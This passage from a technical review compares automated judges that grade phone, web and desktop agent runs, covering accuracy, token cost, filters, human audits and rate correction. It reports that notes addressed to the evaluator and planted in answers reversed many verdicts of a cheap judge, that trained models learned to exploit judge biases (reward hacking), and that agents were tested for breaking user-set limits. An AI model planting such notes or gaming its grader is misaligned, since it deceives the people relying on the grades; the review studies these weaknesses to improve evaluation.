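The closest evidence is Subramanian's test of JEV on the 292 web runs described earlier, 92 of which succeeded. Based on the reported percentages, JEV accepted 49 successes and seven failures at a threshold of 0.5, while Opus 5.5 accepted 50 and six. JEV ranked a random successful run above a random failed one 89.5% of the time, slightly less often than Opus 5.5.

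JEV might therefore replace Opus 5.5 for a first estimate on such runs, but escalating to Opus 5.5 may not improve the verdicts much. JEV missed 43 successes, and Opus 5.5 missed 42. If they mostly missed the same ones, escalating would recover few of them. The tester would then need a fallback that accepts more successes, or a lower threshold for Opus 5.5.

Runs also contain material that could mislead a cheap judge without lowering its confidence. In Subramanian's tests on pairs of answers, inserting a note addressed to the evaluator in the wrong answer reversed 23% of JEV's correct verdicts, but only 0.4% of Opus 5.5's. A web page that an agent visits could contain such a note. Length is another risk, since JEV was about 10 to 12 points less accurate than GPT-5.6 on long texts.

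Phone runs consist mainly of screenshots, so a tester would have to convert them to text for a model like JEV or use a small model that reads images. Either way, the judge's confidence score needs enough different values to let the tester adjust how many verdicts to escalate. *trajectory-judge* (2026), which tested judges on text records of agents' work, ran one judge three times on each of 400 runs and used the share of matching votes as confidence. With three votes and two possible verdicts, that share can only be two-thirds or 100%. It was 100% for 357 verdicts, so a tester could escalate none, the other 43, or all 400.

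## MobileJudgeBench: thirty judges on the same phone runs

Wang and colleagues built MobileJudgeBench from their 931 phone runs and published it in August 2026. It tests judges instead of agents, and every judge grades the same runs. Earlier papers had mostly tested each judge on its own benchmark's runs, so their figures were hard to compare. The comparison gives a recent estimate of what the second stage of two-stage grading costs and which failures it accepts as successes.

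### Six methods and five models

The runs cover 289 tasks in 59 apps and come from six benchmarks. SPA-Bench contributed the most, with 220 runs. Four agents attempted the tasks: M3A with GPT-5-mini, M3A with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, T3A with Llama 3.3 70B, and UI-TARS-72B. According to the human labels, 492 runs succeeded and 439 failed, so a judge can't score well by rejecting every run.

Five of the judging methods come from existing benchmarks:

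- SPA-Bench's judge receives all the screenshots, with marks showing where the agent tapped or scrolled, and detailed guidelines.
- A3's final-state judge receives the last screenshot and its UI tree.
- A3's essential-states judge has a model write a list of states and then looks for them through a moving window.
- AndroidArena's judge reads the actions and screen elements as text, and falls back on screenshots only when a run has no text.
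- AgentRewardBench's judge receives the last screenshot, a list of screen elements and a summary of the steps.

Wang and colleagues wrote the sixth method themselves as a simple baseline. This plain judge receives the instruction, the actions and up to 48 screenshots, shrunk so the longer side is at most 600 pixels. If a run has more than 48 screenshots, a program picks evenly spaced ones, including the first and last. The researchers prompt the model to judge the outcome, to credit success in the middle of a run unless the agent undid it, and to be neither too strict nor too lenient.

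The team ran each method with five models: GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GLM-4.6V and Qwen2.5-VL-72B. This gave 30 judges.

### A plain judge matched the elaborate ones

These are the results with GPT-5-mini, plus a test of WebJudge and a test of the plain judge with only the last screenshot. The token counts include input and output.

| Method, with GPT-5-mini | Accuracy (95% interval) | Precision | Recall | Tokens per run |
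|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge, up to 48 screenshots | 90.8% (88.5–92.8) | 88.3% | 95.1% | 3,500 |
| SPA-Bench's judge | 90.6% (88.4–92.6) | 87.8% | 95.5% | 21,900 |
| AndroidArena's judge | 88.2% (85.7–90.3) | 89.0% | 88.6% | 8,500 |
| WebJudge | 87.6% | 92.2% | about 84% | 70,700 |
| Plain judge, last screenshot only | 83.8% | 86.5% | 82.1% | 1,000 |
| AgentRewardBench's judge | 82.8% (79.7–85.6) | 90.7% | 75.2% | 3,700 |
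| A3, essential states | 78.1% (74.9–81.0) | 92.3% | 63.8% | 18,800 |
| A3, final state | 76.4% (73.2–79.5) | 90.5% | 61.9% | 2,600 |

The plain judge and SPA-Bench's judge are statistically tied, but SPA-Bench's used six times as many tokens. WebJudge used 20 times as many tokens as the plain judge and scored 3.1 points lower, with an interval of 0.9 to 5.4 points. Its fine-tuned version, WebJudge-7B, scored only 76.3%, probably because its training data came from websites.

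The result is similar with other models. In 25 comparisons with the five existing methods, the plain judge was significantly more accurate in 15 and never significantly less accurate. AgentRewardBench's judge had the highest accuracy with GLM and Claude, but its lead of 1.2 points could be due to chance. The token savings depend on the model. Gemini counts images differently, so with that model the plain judge used 14,300 tokens per run, slightly more than SPA-Bench's judge.

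A3's essential-states judge, which requires a run to meet every state on a list, had the highest precision in the table but missed more than a third of the successes. When Wang and colleagues accepted runs that met at least 80% of the states, recall rose to 77.4% and precision fell to 85.6%. Accuracy improved by three points but remained well below the plain judge's.

Showing the judge more screenshots helped up to a point. Going from one to 48 added seven points with GPT-5-mini, but eight evenly spaced screenshots were enough to reach 89.6%. A program that chose screenshots taken after informative actions, such as typing or switching apps, did no better than even spacing. For the same total number of pixels, the judge was about four points less accurate with 192 tiny screenshots than with 48 larger ones.

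Results also change when the same judge grades the same runs again. GPT-5-mini graded a sample of 100 runs three times; six verdicts changed, and accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.1 points. Differences of a point or two between judges are therefore too small to rely on.

A judge that does well on these benchmarks may not be the best on another set of apps. When the team chose the most accurate judge on five of the source benchmarks and tested it on the sixth, it scored an average of 2.2 points below the best judge there. That is a fairly small loss for a tester who can't label many runs.

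### Where a single call falls short

Most of these phone runs are short enough for a judge to cover every step in one call. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on much longer desktop recordings, with a median of 121 steps. People recorded themselves carrying out pairs of similar instructions, and the researchers created failures by swapping the instructions within each pair. In one of these failures, the instruction asks for a triangle in a logo, but the recording shows a pentagon.

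The researchers selected the 528 hardest items because three other models often misjudged them. On these items, the best judge that received the whole run in one call had a balanced accuracy of 77.6%. Balanced accuracy averages a judge's accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing gives 50%. When judges could use tools to choose which screenshots to inspect, GPT-5.5 improved from 68.6% to 80.9%, but Qwen 3.6 27B fell from 77.6% to 70.4%. On the remaining items, single-call judges reached up to 96.0%.

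A single call can also be a poor choice when the grader has to check facts, as in *EVIDENT*, where the judge also traces the agent's claims to the pages it visited. The judge agreed with people 58% to 72% of the time when given raw screenshots. On the same runs, the same model agreed 89% to 97% of the time when it first extracted the visible text and other relevant details. The plain judge's success on phones therefore doesn't mean that extra stages never help.

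### The missing filter

Wang and colleagues left out SPA-Bench's word filter because only SPA-Bench's own tasks have key components. The 90.6% accuracy they report is therefore for the second stage alone, on unfiltered runs. It does not show whether SPA-Bench's complete pipeline is better or worse than the plain judge.

MobileJudgeBench also describes the pipeline as calling the judge "when the match is ambiguous". In Chen and colleagues' original pipeline, every match leads to a judge call, so there is no separate category for ambiguous matches. If a clear match were enough to accept a run, the filter could save judge calls on successes as well as failures.

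SPA-Bench's pipeline is still in use. In October 2026, *From Interaction to Capability* (2026) used the pipeline's single-app evaluator to grade agents on all 50 English Level 3 tasks. So how much would the pipeline's filter save with newer agents?

Wang and colleagues report how often each agent succeeded on the SPA-Bench tasks in their collection. The last column below is an extrapolation that assumes the filter still catches 61% of failures, as estimated earlier for the English test, and rejects no successes.

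| Agent | Runs | Success rate | Estimated share of judge calls saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3A with GPT-5-mini | 67 | 76.1% | 15% |
| UI-TARS-72B | 53 | 49.1% | 31% |
| T3A with Llama 3.3 70B | 51 | 29.4% | 43% |
| M3A with Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49 | 24.5% | 46% |
| All four | 220 | 47.3% | 32% |

Across all four agents, the estimated savings are close to the 31.3% that Chen and colleagues measured, because the average success rate is about the same. For the strongest agent, the estimated savings are only half as large. The actual savings are probably even smaller, because these runs include cross-app tasks, for which the filter has no words to match.

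The strongest agent's failures may also be harder to catch. The plain judge with GPT-5-mini accepted 37.5% of the GPT-5-mini agent's failed runs, compared with 10.7% of the other agents' failures. Some of this gap could be bias toward its own model, but the other four judge models also accepted more of this agent's failures, by an average of about 16 percentage points. If these failures are also harder for a word filter to distinguish from successes, the filter will catch fewer than 61% of them.

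Changing the judge saves many more tokens than filtering does. For the GPT-5-mini agent, a filter in front of SPA-Bench's judge would save roughly 3,200 tokens per run, based on average token use. Replacing that judge with the plain one would save 18,400 and require no annotation. Adding the filter to the plain judge would then save only about 500 more. At the prices used earlier, one cent per call and one dollar to annotate a task, the annotation would pay for itself after nearly 700 runs of the same task. It could take more runs, since a call of 3,500 tokens to a small model may cost less than a cent.

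### Mistakes that a word filter would repeat

A filter could still be worthwhile if it removed the judge's false acceptances. The plain judge with GPT-5-mini wrongly accepted 62 of the 931 runs. If every task had key components and the filter lost 2% of the judge's correct acceptances, it would need to remove at least 12 of those 62 to raise F1. A filter that caught 61% of failures, equally often whether or not the judge caught them, would remove about 38.

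The types of mistakes suggest that independence is too optimistic. Wang and colleagues examined the runs that at least four of the five existing methods misjudged, once with GPT-5-mini and once with Qwen2.5-VL-72B:

| Type of mistake | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|
| **False rejections** | **30** | **7** |
| Last-frame anchoring: relying too much on the last screenshot | 12 | 1 |
| Unfamiliar success state: not recognizing a valid result | 9 | 4 |
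| Invisible state change: the result is not on screen | 7 | 1 |
| Verification gap: no screenshot confirms an important action | 2 | 1 |
| **False acceptances** | **18** | **71** |
| Surface UI match: the screen only resembles the goal | 8 | 17 |
| Constraint violation: missing a condition in the instruction | 5 | 27 |
| Partial completion: accepting part of the task | 5 | 27 |

GPT-5-mini was more often too strict, while Qwen accepted many runs that had failed. Since a filter can only remove acceptances, it can help a lenient judge like Qwen more than a strict one.

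But many of the false acceptances would probably also pass a word filter. In a surface UI match, the screen looks right, so it is likely to contain the right words. For example, the run described earlier showed flights from Hong Kong to London but never identified the cheapest one. In one constraint violation, the task was "Find the nearest parking lot". The agent opened a parking lot in Google Maps, and the judges accepted the run without checking that the lot was the nearest. Any parking lot would match the obvious key components. A word filter has a better chance of catching partial completion, because the missing part may involve a word that never appeared on the screen.

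More screenshots can reduce last-frame anchoring, but surface matches require different evidence. In *VeriCUA* (2026), a judge lists conditions and marks whether the run satisfies each one. If some remain unclear, a second agent inspects the live interface and reports back. *OpenComputer* (2026) uses coded checks that read the application's state directly. These checks agreed with people on 113 of 120 desktop runs, while a model judge that selected relevant screenshots agreed on 95.

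### One screenshot as the first stage

The plain judge, given only the last screenshot, could serve as a filter that needs no annotation. It uses about 1,000 tokens, less than a third as many as the full version. It accepted 404 of the 492 successes and 63 of the 439 failures, so about half of the runs would go on to the second stage. The independent case below is calculated from the two judges' separate results. Wang and colleagues did not test the combination.

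| Arrangement, with GPT-5-mini | Tokens per run | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge, up to 48 screenshots | 3,500 | 88.3% | 95.1% | 0.916 |
| Last screenshot only | 1,000 | 86.5% | 82.1% | 0.842 |
| Last screenshot as a filter, then plain judge, independent errors | 2,800 | 97.7% | 78.1% | 0.868 |
| Last screenshot as a filter, then a perfect judge | – | 100% | 82.1% | 0.902 |

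Even with a perfect second judge, this filter would give a lower F1 than the plain judge alone, because it rejects 18% of the successes. Every run still needs the first call, so halving the number of second calls reduces token use by only about a fifth. The reduction would be about 45% if the filter ran before SPA-Bench's judge, which uses more tokens.

A better first stage would reject a run only when the last screenshot clearly rules out success, such as when the agent is still on the home screen. Wang and colleagues instead prompt for a balanced verdict. A more lenient prompt should wrongly reject fewer successful runs, but it would also send more failed runs to the second stage.

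This tradeoff may suit someone who is collecting training data and can do without some successful runs. *CUA-Universe* (2026), an environment for training agents that use both screens and command lines, filters its data with a judge set to reject partly completed work. People checked a sample and found that 475 of 480 accepted runs were full successes, as were 25 of 480 rejected runs.

### Confidence and votes

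The plain judge also reports high, medium or low confidence with each verdict, but these ratings are little help in deciding which verdicts to escalate. With each of the five models, it reported high confidence for 95% to 100% of its verdicts and never reported low confidence. Escalating only the medium-confidence verdicts would therefore leave most of its mistakes in place.

The number of methods that accept a run is more informative. Wang and colleagues counted the votes of all six methods with GPT-5-mini:

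| Votes needed to accept | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 6 | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| At least 4 of 6 | 92.6% | 84.1% |
| At least 5 of 6 | 95.1% | 67.4% |

Requiring three votes gives an F1 of 0.916, the same as the plain judge alone, but running all six methods takes about 59,000 tokens per run, or 17 times as many. Voting is therefore a poor way to improve overall accuracy, though it lets a tester choose between precision and recall. According to *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), ZeroGUI also uses voting when it produces rewards for training, querying the judge several times and requiring a unanimous vote to reduce false acceptances.

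A tester could also use votes to decide which runs to send to a stronger judge. The plain judge and AgentRewardBench's judge together use about 7,200 tokens, so the tester could run both and escalate only the runs on which they disagree. Nobody has measured how well this works on the 931 runs.

### Ranking agents depends on both kinds of error

Benchmark designers usually care more about how agents rank than about individual verdicts. Wang and colleagues treated each of the four agents on each of the six benchmarks as a separate entry, which gave 24 success rates. They then ranked the entries by each judge's verdicts and compared each ranking with the human one.

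Judges with a higher F1 generally produced rankings closer to the human ranking. The rank correlation between F1 and ranking accuracy was 0.90, with a 95% interval of 0.66 to 0.92. Precision had zero correlation with ranking accuracy. For example, AndroidArena's judge with Claude had one of the highest precisions, 91.1%, but missed a third of the successes and produced the least accurate ranking of all 30 judges.

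High recall doesn't guarantee accurate success rates either. SPA-Bench's judge with Qwen recognized 98.2% of successes but accepted so many failures that its success rates were off by an average of 17 percentage points. The plain judge with GPT-5-mini was off by an average of 5.4 points.

A filter that increases precision but lowers F1 is therefore a bad choice for a leaderboard. This evidence is limited, though, because the judges' F1 scores and the quality of their rankings come from the same runs. The 24 entries also mix easy and hard benchmarks. The GPT-5-mini agent succeeded in 89% of its AndroidArena runs, while the Qwen agent succeeded in 14% of its AndroidWorld runs. A fairly poor judge can put those two in the right order, but ranking similar agents on one benchmark is harder.

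### False acceptances matter more in training

To test judges as a source of rewards, Wang and colleagues trained four versions of a smaller agent, UI-TARS-7B, on easy AndroidWorld tasks. The agent attempted each task eight times, and training reinforced the attempts that received more reward than the average of the eight. One version received rewards based on AndroidWorld's own rules, and the other three received rewards from the plain judge, each using a different model. The researchers then used AndroidWorld's rules to measure how often each trained agent succeeded.

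The table also shows how each source of rewards graded the 205 AndroidWorld runs in MobileJudgeBench, using counts that correspond to the reported percentages.

| Source of rewards | Successes accepted (of 78) | Failures accepted (of 127) | Best success rate, easy tasks | Best success rate, all tasks | After 300 steps, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld's rules | 68 | 1 | 54.6% | 36.8% | 36.8% |
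| GPT-5-mini | 73 | 11 | 45.4% | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59 | 4 | 42.6% | 27.9% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 73 | 18 | 39.9% | 26.4% | 25.9% |

The rules did best, but they had an advantage because they also graded the final test. An agent trained on the rules could learn whatever they require, even where people would disagree. Wang and colleagues therefore treat this result as an upper bound.

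GPT-5.2 and Qwen had the same overall accuracy, 88.8%, but GPT-5.2 was stricter, missing more successes and accepting fewer failures. On the easy tasks, the agent trained with GPT-5.2 reached a success rate 2.7 points higher than the agent trained with Qwen. This fits the idea that rewarding failures does more harm than missing successes, but the two agents were tied on the full set at the end of training. Precision alone doesn't explain the results, since GPT-5-mini accepted more failures than GPT-5.2 and still trained a better agent.

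Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of grading errors in the training of language models. They describe a simple measure of how much useful signal a grader provides when its errors are random:

J = R − F

where R is the share of successes that it accepts and F is the share of failures. Training should progress more slowly as J approaches zero, and the model should get worse if J is negative. From the counts above, J is 0.86 for the rules, 0.85 for GPT-5-mini, 0.79 for Qwen and 0.72 for GPT-5.2. By this measure, Qwen should have trained a better agent than GPT-5.2, but it didn't. One possible reason, which Gupta and Joshi report from an experiment on code, is that false acceptances cost more than false rejections when J is equal.

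The pattern of errors matters as well as their number. In the programming experiments in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026), reversing the grades of every attempt in up to 20% of groups lowered the average result by less than one point. Reversing the grades of 10% of individual attempts lowered the best result by nearly four points, though most of these comparisons rest on only one or two training runs.

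Errors that a model can learn to trigger are more dangerous. In one case that Gupta and Joshi review, a judge tended to accept answers that opened with certain phrases, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:". This can happen even when the judge's error rate is low at the start. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a checker accepted numerical answers that were close to the correct one. When the researchers narrowed it to accept near misses on only one side of the correct answer, it initially accepted fewer wrong answers, but training went worse because the model learned to err in that direction.

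A judge that accepts surface UI matches could have the same effect on a phone agent. If the judge accepts any page of flight results, the agent may learn to stop there without finding the cheapest flight. A word filter would not prevent this, because the agent can also learn to display the required words. Wang and colleagues' experiment doesn't show how often this happens, since they measured the judges' errors on a fixed set of runs by other agents. To find out, they would have to grade samples of the trained agent's runs by hand as training progressed.

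## Human grading and audits of what each stage decides

Testers measure filters and judges against human verdicts, which can also be wrong. In MobileJudgeBench, Wang and colleagues found that two people grading the same phone run agreed on its success 88.4% of the time. In AgentRewardBench, Lù and colleagues found 89.3% agreement on GPT-4o's WebArena runs, the only ones a second expert labeled.

If two annotators are equally accurate and make their errors independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

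agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

where e is each annotator's error rate. An agreement of 88.4% then means that each person misjudges about 6.2% of runs, and 89.3% means about 5.7%. The true rates may be higher, because two people who overlook the same detail will agree on the wrong verdict. By this estimate, one annotator is right about 94% of the time. That is not far above the 90.8% of final labels that the plain judge with GPT-5-mini matched.

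*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) studied whether agents that look for security flaws stay within the limits set by the user. Five people reviewed the same 100 runs and agreed unanimously on only 68. A model judge matched 67 of those 68 verdicts. It also flagged nine runs that the majority considered acceptable, but in eight of them one or two reviewers had seen a violation too. Some apparent judge errors may therefore come from instructions that people also interpret differently.

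### What human grading costs

Published grading times for phone and web runs are hard to find, so the best available figures are for other kinds of agents. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), annotators spent about 20 minutes on a customer-service run and 30 minutes on a coding run, checking errors that a model had flagged. *MAADBench* (2026) estimates the cost of annotating two earlier datasets, using a rate of $20 an hour. One took 27.5 minutes per run, or $9.20, and the other took 115 minutes, or $38, because four more people checked the first annotator's work. These annotators were all looking for errors in individual steps, which should take longer than deciding whether a phone agent succeeded.

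At the same wage, the one dollar per verdict assumed in earlier examples pays for three minutes of work. That may be enough for one person to replay the Temu run, but not for a second opinion and a discussion. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for judges of computer-use agents, had three people label every run and used roughly 800 hours for labeling and review. To save labeling time, it first ran an automatic filter for runs spoiled by network failures or frozen programs. This filter removed runs from the dataset, whereas SPA-Bench's filter marks runs as failures.

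Key elements and other written criteria shift human work from grading every run to preparing and checking every task. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of iPhone tasks in which a model judge checks each run against such criteria. People carried out all 175 candidate tasks by hand and had to correct 44 of them. Some tasks asked for flights that did not exist, and some criteria referred to screens that no agent could reach.

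A person who misgrades a run causes one error, but a person who includes an impossible requirement in a task's key elements can cause every successful run of that task to be rejected. Even if a task has enough runs to justify the annotation, someone has to grade a sample of them to find out whether the key elements work.

### iOSWorld: auditing both verdicts

People graded 128 of the iOSWorld runs by an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6, and Jang and colleagues compared the results with those of the benchmark's judge, GPT-5.4 Mini. The reported figures correspond to these counts:

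| | Judge accepted | Judge rejected |
|---|---|---|
| People said success (52) | 44 | 8 |
| People said failure (76) | 6 | 70 |

One table in the paper gives a human success rate of 35.2%, but the reported errors and F1 fit 52 successes, or 40.6%.

The sample includes both runs the judge accepted and runs it rejected, so it can be used to measure precision (88%) and recall (85%). The judge's overall success rate of 39.1% was close to the rate from human grading, partly because its errors on single-app and multi-app tasks offset each other. On 26 single-app runs, the judge made three false acceptances and no false rejections, which raised the agent's score on those runs by about 12 percentage points. On 58 multi-app runs, it made five false rejections and no false acceptances, which lowered the score on those runs by about 9 points.

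Testers can use the same human verdicts to evaluate other judges. The larger GPT-5.4 accepted only one failed run but rejected 27 of the 52 successful ones, so a tester who chose it for its size would have gotten a much worse judge.

Jang and colleagues then had people grade 64 more runs, half by an agent using Gemini 3 Flash and half by one using GPT-5.4 Mini. The judge agreed with them on 75% of the Gemini runs and 81% of the GPT runs, compared with 89% for the Opus agent. The reported rates imply that the judge rejected nine of the 28 runs that people graded as successes, or 32%, about twice its rate for Opus. The samples are small, and Jang and colleagues note that these annotators had less practice grading together. Still, the results give little reason to assume that a judge's error rates for one agent will hold for another.

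The audit doesn't match the published score either. The judge accepted 50 of the 128 audited runs, but the same Opus agent's published score is 51.9% of 133 tasks, or 69 tasks. The five unaudited runs can't account for the difference, so the audit and the published score must be based on different runs or different verdicts.

### Hippo: auditing only accepted runs

*Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) developed a memory that lets agents learn from past runs. An agent could learn bad habits from a run that succeeded by luck, so the study used a model judge to look for such runs among the 7,937 that WebArena's rules had accepted. The judge flagged 412. In 192 of these, the stored answer included "N/A" and the agent had given no answer, which the rules treated as correct.

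Two people then checked 200 accepted runs, half of which the judge had flagged. The team excluded six runs that had no clear human verdict. The judge's verdict matched the human one on 183 of the remaining 194 runs. In the other 11, the judge wrongly flagged eight runs and missed three lucky successes.

The judge found an estimated two-thirds of lucky successes among all accepted runs, compared with 97% (86 of 89) in the sample. Flagged runs made up half of the sample but only 5% of all accepted runs, and Song and colleagues note that their figures don't correct for this. The three missed cases came from 100 unflagged runs, which represent 7,525 others. When the results for each website are weighted by its number of runs, the judge correctly flagged about 369 lucky successes and missed about 186. This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on only three missed runs.

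The rules had accepted all 200 runs, so the audit could find false acceptances but not false rejections, which were the rules' more common error in AgentRewardBench. A lucky success is not always a false acceptance, since an agent can reach the right result for a bad reason.

Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also sampled accepted runs in *ANCHOR*, which produces training runs for desktop agents. People confirmed 87 of 100 runs that a model had accepted (95% interval 79.0% to 92.2%). At that rate, about 230 of the 1,777 runs in the dataset would be failures. Auditing accepted runs is the right check for training data, but checking a benchmark score would also require sampling rejected runs.

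### ScopeBench: auditing what the rule left undecided

ScopeBench also grades in two stages, but its first stage checks for violations. Each task hides a code that an agent can obtain only by breaking the stated limits. If the agent submits the code, a script counts the run as a violation. A judge examines the remaining runs. In 1,440 runs with stated limits, the script found 227 violations, and the judge flagged 331 of the other 1,213 runs.

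Caldwell and colleagues sampled 50 runs that the judge had flagged and 50 that it had not. An expert graded them without seeing the judge's verdicts and found violations in 36 of the flagged runs and none of the unflagged runs. A simple random sample of 100 would have included only about 27 flagged runs, so the equal split gives a better estimate of how often the judge raises a false alarm.

The split also distorts the error rates, so the team reweighted the results to match the full pile:

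- Of the 331 flagged runs, 72% were real violations, which gives about 238 violations and 93 false alarms.
- Of the 882 unflagged runs, none were violations in the sample, which gives an estimate of zero missed violations.
- The judge therefore cleared 882 of about 975 acceptable runs, or 90.5%.

Without reweighting, the last figure would have been 50 of 64, or 78%.

The expert found no missed violations in 50 runs, but the true rate could still be as high as 7%, which would mean about 63 missed violations among the 882 unflagged runs. The expert did not check the 227 runs that the script had settled. For those, Caldwell and colleagues rely on the design of the tasks, which is reasonable only if no agent can get the code without breaking the limits.

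### Sampling the filter's rejections

An audit of only the judge's verdicts can't show how many successful runs the word filter rejected, because those runs never reach the judge. The tester therefore has to sample the runs the filter rejected as well as those the judge passed and those it failed.

Suppose a filter and a judge grade 1,000 runs, and people check 50 random runs from each pile:

| Pile | Runs | Audited | Successes found | Estimated successes in the pile |
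|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected by the filter | 600 | 50 | 2 | 24 |
| Rejected by the judge | 100 | 50 | 10 | 20 |
| Accepted by the judge | 300 | 50 | 45 | 270 |

Two successes in 50 is 4%, so the filter wrongly rejected an estimated 24 successes. The 95% interval for the rate is 0.5% to 13.7%, or between 3 and 82 successes. If the estimates for the other piles are right, the filter could have passed from 78% to 99% of all successes. Auditing 50 runs is enough to detect a very bad filter, but not to tell a good one from a mediocre one. If people checked 200 of the rejected runs and found eight successes, the interval would narrow to between about 10 and 46 wrongly rejected successes.

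The two stages together have an estimated recall of 270 / 314, or 86%. Leaving out the filter's rejections would give 270 / 290, or 93%.

An audit can also miss every success that the filter wrongly rejected. In the worked example from the section on savings, the filter rejected 368 runs, including eight successes. A random sample of 50 rejected runs would contain none of those eight about 31% of the time.

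Human errors matter most among the runs the filter rejected, because so few of them are real successes. If an annotator misjudged 6% of runs, 50 failures would produce three apparent successes on average. The error rate should be lower here, since many of the rejected runs are obvious failures. Both successes in the example could still be mistakes, so a second person should check them before the tester concludes that the filter was wrong.

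The choice of runs matters as well as their number. Lost successes tend to cluster in tasks with a faulty key element, so 50 runs of 50 different tasks will usually give a better estimate than ten runs of each of five tasks. A tester could also sample more heavily from runs where lost successes are likely, such as those in which the agent reported success or only one word was missing, but would then need to reweight the results, as in ScopeBench.

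### Correcting the success rate

The same audit can correct the success rate that the two stages report. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines automatic verdicts on many items with human verdicts on a few. In outline,

corrected rate = reported rate + average of (human verdict − automatic verdict)

where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, and the average comes from the audited runs. If people sampled some piles more heavily than others, each pile counts in proportion to its real size.

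In the example, the reported success rate is 30%, or 300 of 1,000 runs. The audit suggests that 30 of the 300 accepted runs were failures, and that the judge rejected 20 successes and the filter rejected 24. Correcting for these errors adds a net 14 successes, which raises the rate to 31.4%, with a 95% interval of roughly 27.5% to 35.3%.

If the tester ignored the automatic verdicts and had people grade 150 random runs, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points instead of four. To reach four points without the automatic verdicts, people would have to grade about 350 runs. The filter and the judge therefore save human work even though neither is fully reliable. Nearly two-thirds of the remaining variance in the estimate comes from runs the filter rejected, so extra audits would be most useful there.

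This method requires people to grade a random sample from each pile, drawn from the runs whose success rate the tester wants to correct, and their verdicts must be correct. The filter and the judge don't need to be accurate, although poor ones widen the interval.

The Rogan–Gladen formula introduced earlier can instead reuse R and F from an old audit. ScopeBench applies it to the judge's pile, where R is the share of violations that the judge detects (100%) and F is the share of acceptable runs that it wrongly flags (9.5%). For Claude Opus 4.8, the judge flagged 22.7% of the runs that the script had left undecided, so the corrected rate in that pile is

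(22.7% − 9.5%) / (100% − 9.5%) = 14.6%

The script had already found violations in 9.4% of this model's runs. Adding 14.6% of the remaining 90.6% gives a total violation rate of 22.6%, down from 30.0% before the correction.

Caldwell and colleagues used one pair of values for all eight models, but in the iOSWorld audits the judge's error rates differed enough between agents to change the corrected success rate. If the judge reported a success rate of 40% for a new agent, correcting it with the error rates measured on the Opus agent would give 42%, while using the combined rates from the other two agents would give 48%. The tester therefore needs new human verdicts when the agent or the apps change, including some on runs that the filter rejected.
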